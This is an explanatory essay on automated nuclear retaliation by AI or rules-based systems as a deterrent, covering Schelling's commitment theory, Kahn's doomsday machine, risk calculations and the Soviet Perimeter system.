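# Automated retaliation by AI as a deterrent, and the arms race it could start

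## What is an automated retaliatory AI, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An automated retaliatory AI is a computer system that can order a strike in response to an attack without waiting for a human to decide. People choose its targets and switch it on, and the software then works out whether an attack has happened and sends the launch order. Most of the debate is about nuclear weapons, where the idea goes back to the Cold War, but such a system could also launch cyberattacks. "Revenge engine" is an informal name for it, and writers in strategic studies usually call it "automated retaliation" or a "dead hand".

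The purpose is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades because each expected a nuclear attack to bring a nuclear reply. A reply by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack is called a second strike. For example, a British submarine would be carrying out a second strike if it fired its missiles after London had been destroyed. Planners can aim a second strike at cities and industry (countervalue targeting) or at the enemy's remaining weapons and command posts (counterforce targeting).

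### How a surprise attack could prevent the reply

Deterrence of this kind depends on the reply actually coming, and a surprise attack could stop it in several ways.

An attack may kill a state's leaders or cut the links through which they could order a reply. Strategists call an attack meant to do this decapitation, and one example is a missile fired at the capital from a submarine close offshore. Some states are more exposed than others. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centres and have less infrastructure to fall back on, which raises concerns about single points of failure.

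The attack may also destroy the weapons needed to retaliate. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, so a state that expects to lose them can choose launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that leaders would have about 15 minutes to decide if the attack came by intercontinental missile. Bruce Blair (2020), a former US missile launch officer, argued in *Loose Cannons* that even the American version of launch on warning is infeasible and unsafe, given the limits of the warning and command systems. He added that waiting to retaliate depends on the same vulnerable command system.

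Leaders who survive an attack with working weapons may still choose not to retaliate. Deterrence has already failed by then, and killing millions of people in the attacking country would bring nobody back and might provoke another salvo. An enemy who expects the survivors to reason this way has less to fear. A computer would not hesitate for these reasons unless somebody programmed it to, as an article in War on the Rocks observes, and this is much of the appeal of automation.

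Hruby and Miller, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, give three reasons why a state might consider automated launch: the loss of its leader, the loss of its weapons, and a belief that war has become too fast for people to respond in time.

States have tried to solve the problem without machines, usually through predelegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates in advance to launch if nobody can reach the leaders. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe the instructions President Eisenhower authorised in 1957, which allowed US commanders to use nuclear weapons when there was no time for a presidential decision. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders held such authority.

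Orders written in advance may not suit the attack that occurs. Feaver and Geers cite an October 1968 memo about a plan for responding to an attack if the president was dead or missing. In some circumstances, the plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. President Johnson's advisers recommended changes so that the response could be limited to one of the two countries, and so that a conventional attack would not trigger a nuclear response. A machine carrying out the earlier plan might have destroyed a country that had not attacked.

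James Winnefeld, a retired US admiral, has proposed another approach, which Hruby and Miller summarise as "decide under attack". While the missiles were still in the air, the president would decide what should happen if he or she died. Nobody would act on the decision until several nuclear explosions had been confirmed and some hours had passed.

Under predelegation, Winnefeld's proposal and automated retaliation, a person decides in advance what the reply will be. The three differ in who later judges that it is time to carry it out. Under predelegation, a commander makes that judgement and can consider things the instructions left out. In an automated system, software makes it from sensor data.

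### Detecting, authorising and carrying out

Retaliation depends on nuclear command and control, which comprises the sensors, communications, people and rules a state uses to detect an attack and to order or forbid a launch. Saltini and colleagues cite some estimates that the American version consists of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. General Anthony Cotton, when he headed the US command responsible for nuclear forces, summarized the job of nuclear command and control as knowing when to shoot, knowing that the order is authentic and knowing when to stop.

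For present purposes any retaliatory system has three parts. Something detects the attack, something authorises the reply, and something carries it out. (Saltini and colleagues draw a similar picture, with sensors, command and control, and "shooters" joined by a communications network.)

In the United States, satellites first detect the heat of a missile launch. Ground radars then track the missile's path, and military analysts in Colorado check whether the alarm is real before they pass it on. A retaliatory system could instead wait for nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Explosions are much stronger evidence of an attack than a radar track, but waiting for them means losing any weapons in the target area.

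In the United States, the president alone can authorise a nuclear strike. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff must act together, according to Arceneaux's *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023). Missile, submarine and bomber crews then carry out the order.

One of these parts can be automated without the others. Retaliation is automated, in the sense used here, when a machine can authorise it. A ballistic missile already flies to its target without human help, but nobody calls that automated retaliation. The same applies to Poseidon, the nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia announced in 2018. Hruby and Miller think it is probably semi-autonomous, though Russia has not disclosed how much of its steering is automated. Even if it can steer itself to a target, it can't necessarily determine that war has begun.

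An automated retaliatory system does not need sophisticated AI. Hruby and Miller distinguish rules-based AI, which follows "if this, then that" instructions written by people, from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large sets of examples and gives probabilistic answers. A few rules connected to seismic sensors would be enough for a crude system. Machine learning could combine many more kinds of evidence and perhaps choose targets at the last moment, but it would have almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from.

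### From decision aid to doomsday machine

The mildest use of AI is to help with warning. Software might compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known launches from the same place and show an analyst how well they match, while people still make every decision. AI may already be used in this way. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that participants in a workshop believed AI was in use in parts of nuclear command and control, mainly early warning and signals processing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, however, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as part of nuclear command and control, because he also considers it almost certain that AI will enter the surrounding intelligence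 and conventional military networks.

An AI can go further and recommend what to do. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, gives the example of software that might advise a president, in the confusion of a nuclear war, that other weapons had already destroyed certain targets. The president would still authorise the strike, but would be relying on the software's account of the war. People under stress tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop sensibly distinguished advice that people have time to check from advice that supports a rapid decision and that nobody can check. When nobody can check the advice, human authorisation may be a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

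The next type of system gives a surviving officer and crew in a deep bunker the power to launch if its sensors detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact with the leadership. Most accounts of Perimeter, the Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand, describe something like this. Retaliation can go ahead without the leaders, but it still depends on a human decision because the officer can refuse.

A machine that launches unless a person stops it removes the human decision to launch. Military writers would say that the human has moved from "in the loop", where a person makes the final decision, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a continuing lack of shared understanding of what these labels mean. But a retaliatory system is meant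 for use when its supervisors are dead or cut off, so nobody would be left to step in. The power to intervene therefore protects against false alarms in peacetime, provided that someone notices in time, but against very little after a real decapitation strike.

The most extreme version is a machine that even its builders cannot stop. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, imagined one that would destroy everyone if an enemy crossed a stated line, and named it the doomsday machine. Removing the off switch has a certain logic as a threat, even though it looks insane as engineering. If a person can stop the machine, an enemy can hope to frighten or persuade that person into doing so.

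### AI that hunts for weapons

Much of the writing on AI and nuclear war is about counterforce AI, which finds or disables the enemy's weapons. It might search satellite images for a missile launcher hidden in a forest and pass the location to a drone already circling nearby. Counterforce AI could help a state attack first and avoid retaliation, whereas a retaliatory AI is useful to a state after it has been attacked.

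This matters because many second-strike forces survive by hiding. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that an attacker must find a mobile launcher or submarine and then track it until a weapon arrives. Machine learning is good at finding faint signals in large amounts of data, so it could make both tasks easier. Experts disagree about how soon this could happen. In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi doubts that the oceans are close to becoming transparent. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, is "profoundly worried" and thinks planners cannot count on hiding large submarines even over the next five to ten years.

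A state that fears a rival's AI could defeat its retaliation has a reason to want automated retaliation. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states least sure they could strike back after a nuclear attack to be the most willing to accept the risks of automation. The fear need not be well founded. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) describes a worrying scenario in which a state adopts untested technology, or changes its nuclear doctrine, merely because it believes a rival's AI has this ability.

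Automation is a poor solution to this fear, though, because a machine that can act in place of a dead president still can't replace a destroyed missile. If the weapons are in danger, automation helps only by firing them sooner. That means launching on warning, based on sensor data, before any explosion has confirmed the attack.

Whether any of this helps or harms strategic stability depends partly on the definition. Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear state has reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Two rivals whose missile submarines cannot be found come close to this, because neither could disarm the other. Boulanin's volume defines stability by states' confidence that no adversary can undermine their deterrent, and a reliable dead hand ought to increase that confidence. Arceneaux defines it as the ability of states to get through crises without escalating to nuclear use.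 By that definition, a dead hand that sometimes fires by mistake would be destabilizing, even if it gave its owner more confidence.

### Always and never

Every nuclear state wants its weapons to work whenever its leaders order a launch, and never to go off otherwise. Feaver and Geers call this the "always-never dilemma", because measures that help with one goal tend to undermine the other. Extra locks and approvals make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they slow a real response and add steps that a decapitating attack could disrupt. Predelegation, which lets commanders order a launch if Washington is destroyed, makes retaliation more reliable but an unauthorised launch more likely. Those commanders must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order, so they could also issue an invalid one that looked valid to the crews below.

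Automated retaliation goes about as far as possible toward ensuring that weapons always launch after an attack, but it weakens, to a similar degree, the assurance that they never launch in error. The machine must be able to launch without help from the leaders, so a sensor fault, a software fault or a network intruder could set off the same chain of events as a real attack.

Arceneaux classifies states by whether they give their forces the ability to launch in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. A retaliatory machine gets that ability when somebody switches it on. If it runs all the time, it has years in which to make a mistake. Leaders could keep it off until a crisis begins, but raising readiness at that point can look to the other side like preparation for an attack, and the machine would be off if an attack came without a crisis beforehand.

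## Why might an enemy believe a threat that a machine would carry out?

A threat deters an enemy only if it is what strategists call credible, meaning that the enemy expects the state to carry it out. Nuclear retaliation is hard to make credible because the survivors of an attack may see no point in it. Kahn wrote in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that even an angry president might decide, once he had calmed down, that revenge made less sense than saving what was left (reproduced in Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010).

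The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known answer. He argued that deterrence depends on what the enemy believes before attacking, and that a state can change that belief by limiting its own choices after an attack.

### Giving up the choice

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explains the idea with the example of a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He wants to pay $16,000, but if he just says that this is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes a legally binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

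A commitment is a step someone takes to remove or penalise one of their own later choices so that others believe their threat or promise. A buyer who makes a commitment, for example, has fewer options but can get a better deal because of it.

Nuclear strategists usually illustrate the value of giving up control with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to. In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) compare automating nuclear weapons to throwing away the wheel, because leaders who hand the launch decision to a computer can't hold back a launch if they have doubts.

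In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling uses the example of an army that burns the bridge behind it. An enemy who expected the army to run away must now consider what the army will do if it can't retreat. Schelling thought a state would not be crazy to commit itself in this way, even to a threat to blow up the world, provided that the enemy understood what would follow if it crossed the line and was in control of its own actions. Otherwise the commitment could be suicidal, because the threat might not stop the enemy.

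Some leaders have tried to get the same effect just by talking. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." According to Harriman, Khrushchev's colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy announced that he would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring a full retaliatory response. Schelling noted that this probably contradicted Kennedy's own policy of responding in proportion to the provocation. He still thought the threat had some credibility, and that just stating it must have made a full-scale war somewhat more likely if a missile had been fired.

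Schelling did not want the United States to depend on performances of this kind. A person who promises to act automatically can still break the promise, and some people wanted a firmer commitment. Schelling mentions French commentators who proposed a legal arrangement to put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control. France could have hurt the Soviet Union but would have suffered mortal damage in return, so its threat was hard to believe as long as a politician could call it off.

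### Leaving something to chance

Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance", which a state can make without giving up the choice completely. Normally a state has to say that it *will* act if the enemy crosses a line, because saying that it *may* act amounts to admitting that it may not. The exception is when the outcome is partly outside the state's control.

His example is accidental war. Suppose the Soviet Union starts a crisis. Both sides put their forces on alert and react faster, so a false alarm or a panicking officer is more likely to cause a war that neither side wants. Soviet leaders may be sure that no American president would deliberately start a nuclear war over the issue, but they still have to worry about an accidental one. A state can even create a small risk of war on purpose. If it threatens certain war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, it has to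 fight or back down. A threat that carries a one-in-twenty chance of war gives it a third option, which is to accept the risk and wait, knowing that war will probably not come.

The chance that an unreliable retaliatory machine will go off deters an enemy only if the enemy can reduce that chance by behaving better. In Schelling's example, the risk rises when the Soviet Union makes trouble and falls when it stops, which gives Soviet leaders a reason to stop. A machine that becomes more likely to fire during a crisis has some of this effect. But if a software fault could launch the missiles on a quiet day in peacetime, the enemy can do nothing to reduce that risk, so it adds danger without deterring the enemy.

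### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn (1960) took automatic retaliation to its limit to see what was wrong with it. He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy the earth. Its owner buries it thousands of feet underground and connects it to a computer that receives data from thousands of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device.

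Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He thought the machine would do better than any existing or proposed weapon on all of these except controllability.

The machine is obviously frightening. It is inexorable because an enemy could hardly destroy it in time (the signal to detonate travels faster than a bomb's shock wave) and no human operator could lose his nerve or give in to threats. It is persuasive because anyone can understand what it does. It is also cheap compared with what the superpowers were already spending on weapons.

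More surprisingly, Kahn thought an accidental or unauthorised detonation was less likely with a doomsday machine than with the missile submarines, silo-based missiles and airborne bombers of the time, though still too likely to accept. Those forces had many crews and many buttons, whereas the doomsday machine was so simple that engineers should be able to see where it might go wrong. This argument doesn't carry over well to AI, because software that learns from examples and interprets ambiguous warnings isn't simple in the way Kahn had in mind, as a rule that counts nuclear explosions is.

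Kahn thought the machine could not be controlled well enough, because nobody would have a chance to intervene. "A failure will kill too many people, and kill them too automatically," he wrote. Replacing the computer with a button for the leaders would not make it acceptable, because neither the United States nor its allies would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He thought most decision makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even make concessions amounting to surrender, than buy the machine.

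He had some evidence for this. In two years of briefings, he found that senior officers and civilians all rejected the idea, except for some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who in his view had focused only on making deterrence as effective as possible.

A second version, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", extends automatic threats to lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Apart from the rival machine that the Soviet Union would rush to build, Kahn's main objection was that nobody could write the code clearly enough, so the world would end the first time the two sides interpreted a rule differently. This objection is weaker for a rule about nuclear explosions on home territory than for one about, say, "intervention" in a neighbouring country. Troops, weapons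 deliveries and intelligence sharing might all count as intervention, and somebody would have to decide in advance which of them deserved a nuclear strike.

An AI connected to an ordinary nuclear arsenal is closer to Kahn's "Suicide Pact Machine" than to his doomsday machine, because it would not destroy the earth. The Suicide Pact Machine makes a nuclear attack lead automatically to the destruction of both countries. (*On Thermonuclear War*, reprinted in part as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), calls its version the "Homicide Pact Machine".) Kahn thought it had many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in a less extreme form, but was more dangerous as an idea because people no longer found it bizarre.

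Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) parodied the doomsday machine and is responsible for much of its fame. In the film, a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union without the president's permission. The Soviet Union has a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, protests that the whole point of the machine is lost if its owner keeps it secret.

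The plot breaks both of Schelling's conditions, because the Americans don't know about the machine and their president doesn't control his own forces. Even if the Soviet Union had announced the machine on time, it could not have deterred a general whose mind was already made up. Schelling had already made the point about secrecy with his house buyer, who gives up his flexibility for nothing if he keeps quiet about his bet.

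### How likely does a reply have to be?

A simple calculation shows how much a machine could add to deterrence. Suppose an attacker would gain G if no reply came and lose L if one did, and call the chance of a reply p. On average, attacking is worth:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is less than zero, so the attacker does better by staying at peace, whenever p is greater than G/(G + L).

Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that L is usually far larger than G. If G is 10 and L is 990, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%. An attacker would have to be more than 99% sure of escaping retaliation for an attack to be worth trying. Wohlstetter quotes a similar observation by Kahn, that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of a smaller punishment.

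If an enemy already believes that a state is 90% likely to reply, attacking that state is worth −890 to the enemy on average. A machine that made the reply certain would lower this to −990, but the enemy already had no reason to attack, so the last ten percentage points of certainty add almost no deterrence.

The machine helps much more if the enemy thinks it can prevent the reply. Suppose the enemy has found a way to kill the leaders and cut their communications, and puts the chance of a reply at 0.5%. Attacking is then worth +5 on average. A machine that raised the chance to 5% would bring this down to −40, so even an unreliable dead hand could deter the attack. This requires that enough weapons survive for the machine to launch, and that the enemy would have been extremely confident of its plan without the machine. Such confidence is hard to imagine against a country with several missile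 submarines at sea, but easier to imagine against one with a few missiles and a single command bunker.

The gain can also be large when a state makes threats on behalf of its allies. Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. President de Gaulle asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. An enemy has more reason to doubt that a state will retaliate for an attack on an ally, because retaliating invites an attack on the state's own cities, which might otherwise be spared.

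But allies may not welcome automated retaliation. Kahn argued that a threat of all-out war made to protect an ally is too dangerous for the ally to live with if it is credible, and offers no protection if it isn't.

Threats made for conquest are the hardest to believe. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Carrying out this threat would risk Russia's own destruction for the sake of a small neighbour. The threat might be more believable if a computer would launch the weapons as soon as its sensors detected NATO forces. The paper's surveys in Britain give this some support, though the results were modest and uneven. The same technology that protects a state from a surprise attack could therefore help it to seize territory. Kahn similarly worried about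 how a state with a doomsday machine would behave. He thought it was unlikely to threaten the whole world with the machine, and more likely to use it as protection while acting as aggressively as it pleased towards its neighbours.

In the calculation so far, an attacker loses nothing by waiting. In a crisis this may be false. A state that expects the other side to strike first may prefer to attack, even if it expects heavy losses. If it expects to lose W on average by waiting, the threshold rises to (G + W)/(G + L). With W at 500, the chance of a reply has to exceed 51% to deter an attack. With W at 950 it has to exceed 96%, so a 90% chance is no longer enough and the extra certainty from a machine becomes valuable after all.

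But the machine may raise W. A rival who thinks the machine could fire by mistake has more to fear from waiting, and so a stronger reason to attack it and the weapons it controls. Kahn asked who would want to live in the same world as a hostile force that might start a war inadvertently. He advised the United States not to look "trigger-happy" or accident-prone, because specialists on the Soviet Union mostly agreed that Soviet leaders might strike if they thought an American attack was coming.

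### The break-even condition

Better deterrence is worth having only if the machine does not start more wars than it prevents. Automated retaliation reduces the expected damage from nuclear war only if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of accidental war. This break-even condition assumes, for simplicity, that every nuclear war would be equally destructive.

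Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.2% a year and the machine cuts it in half, to 0.1%. If the machine also has a 0.3% chance each year of starting a war by mistake, the total risk is 0.4%, twice the original. Over fifty years at constant risk, the chance of at least one war is about 10% without the machine and about 18% with it.

These numbers are only illustrations, but whatever the true figures, a machine can't reduce the risk of attack below zero. A state that faces a 0.2% yearly risk therefore cannot benefit from a machine whose accident risk is higher than 0.2%, even if the machine deters every attack. The safer a state already is, the more reliable its machine would have to be. A state with a secure second-strike force could tolerate very little accident risk, and it also has the least to gain from the extra certainty.

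Kahn asked people to make a version of this choice, between a system that no attack could defeat but that carried a 1% risk of accidental war, and a system that was safe from accidents but that a clever attack might defeat. Most chose the second. Under the break-even condition, whether they were right depends on how likely the clever attack was. If the chance was well above 1%, they picked the more dangerous system. They may have felt that starting a war by accident is worse than suffering one, a difference not included in the calculation.

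Wars also differ in how destructive they are, which can make the condition much stricter. Kahn considered a weapon that makes deterrence more reliable but multiplies the possible deaths by ten. Even if it never malfunctioned, such a weapon would have to reduce the chance of war by more than 90% to be justified. An automated system could be more destructive than human retaliation because surviving leaders might answer a small attack with a small strike, or stop after the first salvo, while a machine with a fixed plan would not.

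### Could a rival check?

Everything above depends on what the enemy believes, and a state might struggle to convince anyone that it had handed over its nuclear weapons to a computer. The enemy knows that political leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, and that the risk of an accident gives them another reason to keep it.

Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share the software's source code to prove that the threat is real, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. Even with the code, an inspector would need to know that the same code was running on the real system, that the system could launch missiles, and that nobody had switched it off since the inspection. The more an inspector learned about the sensors and communication links, the easier it would be to plan an attack on them.

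A state that can't prove its automated retaliation system is real has an incentive to bluff. It could announce a dead hand, perhaps build a bunker to make the claim convincing, and never switch the system on. If its enemies believed the bluff, the state would get the deterrence without the risk of accidents.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that rivals can get some evidence about the threat from spies and intercepted communications. They add that a public announcement puts a leader's reputation at stake, and that a dictator who doesn't trust his own officers might plausibly prefer a computer. A state that is losing a war and has little left to lose might also seem willing to take the risk of automating retaliation.

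They also argue that an automated threat can work even if the target isn't certain that the machine exists. The threshold calculation supports this, at least for a surprise attack. Suppose an attacker is sure that no human would retaliate, but thinks there is a 5% chance that a working machine exists. The chance of retaliation is then also 5%, well above the 1% needed. But this is also an argument against building the machine, since a rumour would deter nearly as well without the risk of an accidental launch.

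Bluffing is less likely to work when the other side has a lot at stake. If NATO's members valued stopping the conquest of Estonia at 300 and expected to lose 700 in a nuclear strike, they would be deterred only if they thought the chance of a strike was above 30%. A Russian claim of automated retaliation that they thought only 5% likely to be true would not stop them. So a doubtful claim of automation is least likely to be enough for the threats that most need added credibility.

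### Code that its owner can change

Even an enemy convinced that the machine exists and is switched on may doubt the threat, because the owner may still be able to switch it off. Schelling saw this problem long before anyone proposed using AI. He thought it would be hard to stop the Soviet Union from expecting the Americans to reconsider at the last moment and find a way to give it what his children called "one more chance".

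Schelling's house buyer had the same problem. The seller can look for the third person who accepted the bet and offer him a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling concluded that most contracts of this kind only move the negotiation to somebody else. A launch program works in much the same way if an engineer or a general has the password, because the enemy can then pressure that person instead of the president.

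After a successful decapitation strike, nobody with the authority to change the program may be left, in which case even a program that was easy to change in peacetime will run as written. If the leaders survive, the machine will still retaliate unless they act to stop it, whereas without the machine they would have to order the retaliation themselves. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would need to leave them alive, with working communications and enough time to decide to call it off.

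When a state makes a threat to protect allies or to support conquest, however, its leaders are alive and well informed as the crisis develops, and they can change the code at any time before the enemy crosses the line. Automation therefore binds a state least in the situations where its leaders' willingness to act is most in doubt. They could fix this by removing the off switch, but then nobody could stop the machine after a false alarm, which is Kahn's objection.

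A commitment that nobody can withdraw is also dangerous if the other side has made one. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, with each letter becoming binding when its author signs it. If their letters cross, they may be bound to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. If two nuclear powers bound themselves to incompatible threats in this way, the result would be war.

Recent work in game theory suggests that a state could automate something less dangerous than the strike. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that holds something a challenger wants. The challenger doesn't know whether the defender cares enough to fight for it. Traditionally, a defender can prove that it does in two ways. It can "burn money" by spending heavily in advance, for example on a large military exercise. Or it can "burn bridges"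 by ensuring that backing down later would hurt it, for example by staking its reputation on a public threat.

Burning bridges works very well if the penalty for backing down is large enough. The defender never suffers the penalty if the challenger stays away. But if nothing can deter the challenger, a defender that doesn't care much about the prize can be trapped in a war it would rather have avoided. If the penalty is too small, defenders can bluff, and challengers that suspect a bluff will sometimes end up at war with a defender that meant its threat.

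The authors propose that the defender commit to a rule for sending signals before it knows how determined it will be to fight. The rule might be to hold an exercise if it turns out to be determined and do nothing otherwise. The defender remains free to fight or back down. They prove that, when the defender can't make the penalty for backing down large enough, this arrangement leaves it better off than burning bridges and makes war less likely.

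The signal can also be very cheap. Normally an exercise has to be expensive, or a state that isn't determined would copy it. Under a binding rule the state can't choose to copy it, so the two signals only have to look different. Spending money can even signal a lack of determination. If the defender is likely to be determined, the best rule is to do nothing when it is determined and burn money when it isn't, because it then spends less often.

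Laws and automated algorithms are proposed as ways to put such a rule into practice. One precedent given is DEFCON, the American system of alert levels. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Soviet Union would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert, and that the alert was using up large quantities of spare parts. But the proofs assume that the defender can bind itself to the rule, and they do not show that a law or an algorithm would do this. A government that can repeal the law or edit the algorithm has the same problem as the owner of a retaliatory machine.

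The paper therefore gives weak support to automated retaliation, even though it recommends commitment and mentions nuclear automation. The algorithm it proposes would control a signal and leave the decision to fight with people. For example, the algorithm might issue warnings that trigger costly preparations, or use up ammunition without hurting anyone. A mistaken signal would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, but it could still do harm in a crisis. Kahn described how one side's precautions can look aggressive to the other, which then takes precautions of its own, until the two reach a point of no return.

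## How did the Soviet Perimeter system work, and what did the United States do instead?

The Soviet Union built the Perimeter command system so that a launch order could still reach its missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985, and Russia appears to still have it. No other state is known to have come so close to automated retaliation, but specialists disagree about how close Perimeter is, partly because much of the evidence comes from retired officers and officials who contradict one another.

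### Why Soviet leaders feared decapitation

In the second half of the 1960s, rival Soviet missile designers promoted different nuclear strategies, a dispute that became known as the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending that the country ride out an attack and then retaliate (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, writes that the Soviet Union did not rely on launch on warning partly because of geography. It had no radars far enough forward to detect American missiles early, so its leaders would have had very little time to decide.

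Hardened silos protected the Soviet missiles, at least while American warheads were too inaccurate to destroy most of them. Getting a launch order to the missiles was harder. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had served in the first Soviet division of intercontinental missiles, realized that the "brains" of the nuclear forces were more vulnerable than the rockets, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Signal, an early attempt at an automatic command system, dates from 1967. It could issue 30 ready-made orders, according to *The Soviet Nuclear Defense System*, an article on a radio hobbyists' website.

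American policy then made Soviet planners more worried. Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter signed in 1980, called for more selective nuclear strikes, and press accounts suggested that Soviet leaders and command posts would be early targets. From 1983 the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the defence department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, said the Pershings' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. His department treated the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night.

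Kataev was taking part in an interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces. According to Hines and Mishulovich's *Summary of Interview*, Korobushin believed that the United States was willing and able to strike first. He based this partly on the flying command posts that the United States kept so that it could retaliate if Washington was destroyed. He saw them as a sign that an attack was coming, and said that the Soviet Union had developed "a similar but better system" in 1977.

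His fear was common. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published a Pentagon contractor's study based on dozens of these interviews. Virtually all the Soviet interviewees said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. One general recalled that during a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to know whether this was definitely an exercise.

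### From alarm to launch

Podvig explains that Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. Someone at the top first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for transmitting one.

If the early-warning system reported a large number of incoming missiles, officers at the General Staff's command centre would check the report and set up a conference call, probably including the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals known as nuclear suitcases. This command did not order a launch, so they could send it on uncertain evidence.

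The preliminary command also gave at least one reserve command post the power to launch if certain conditions were met. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, describes a "fail deadly" message that carried part of the codes needed to unlock the missiles. The General Staff would send it from its underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker about 40 miles to the south.

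The reserve post then needed evidence that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Korobushin said the sensors measured light, radioactivity and a sudden rise in air pressure, and other witnesses mention seismic sensors. Requiring several signals at once would help rule out an earthquake or a lightning strike.

Besides detecting explosions, the post had to establish that it had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. Nicholas Thompson, whose 2009 Wired article made Perimeter widely known, told KPBS (2009) that the system would shut itself off if it could still reach its superiors. If it couldn't, the power to launch passed to a junior official in the bunker. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that three officers were on duty there.

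The command rockets were built to relay the order to missiles across the Soviet Union after an attack that might have destroyed telephone lines and radio masts. They carried radio equipment and sat in silos hardened to withstand a pressure of about 3,400 pounds per square inch, more than twice the protection Korobushin claimed for ordinary missiles. According to Blair, a buried antenna would send the order to launch sites up to 600 miles away. The rockets would then fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting the signal to fire, and the missiles below would launch without any action by their crews.

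American intelligence watched a test of this chain on 13 November 1984 but took it for two ordinary launches, 40 minutes apart. The General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which took off towards a test range in Kamchatka.

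The test is good evidence that the rockets worked, but much weaker evidence about what would have triggered their launch in a war, because no bombs had exploded and the General Staff was alive and had started the exercise.

### Did a person have to decide?

According to Blair, a small team in the radio bunker carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was "totally automated", with the equipment itself detecting the attack and composing the launch order. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists whom the New York Times had consulted thought this unlikely but by no means impossible.

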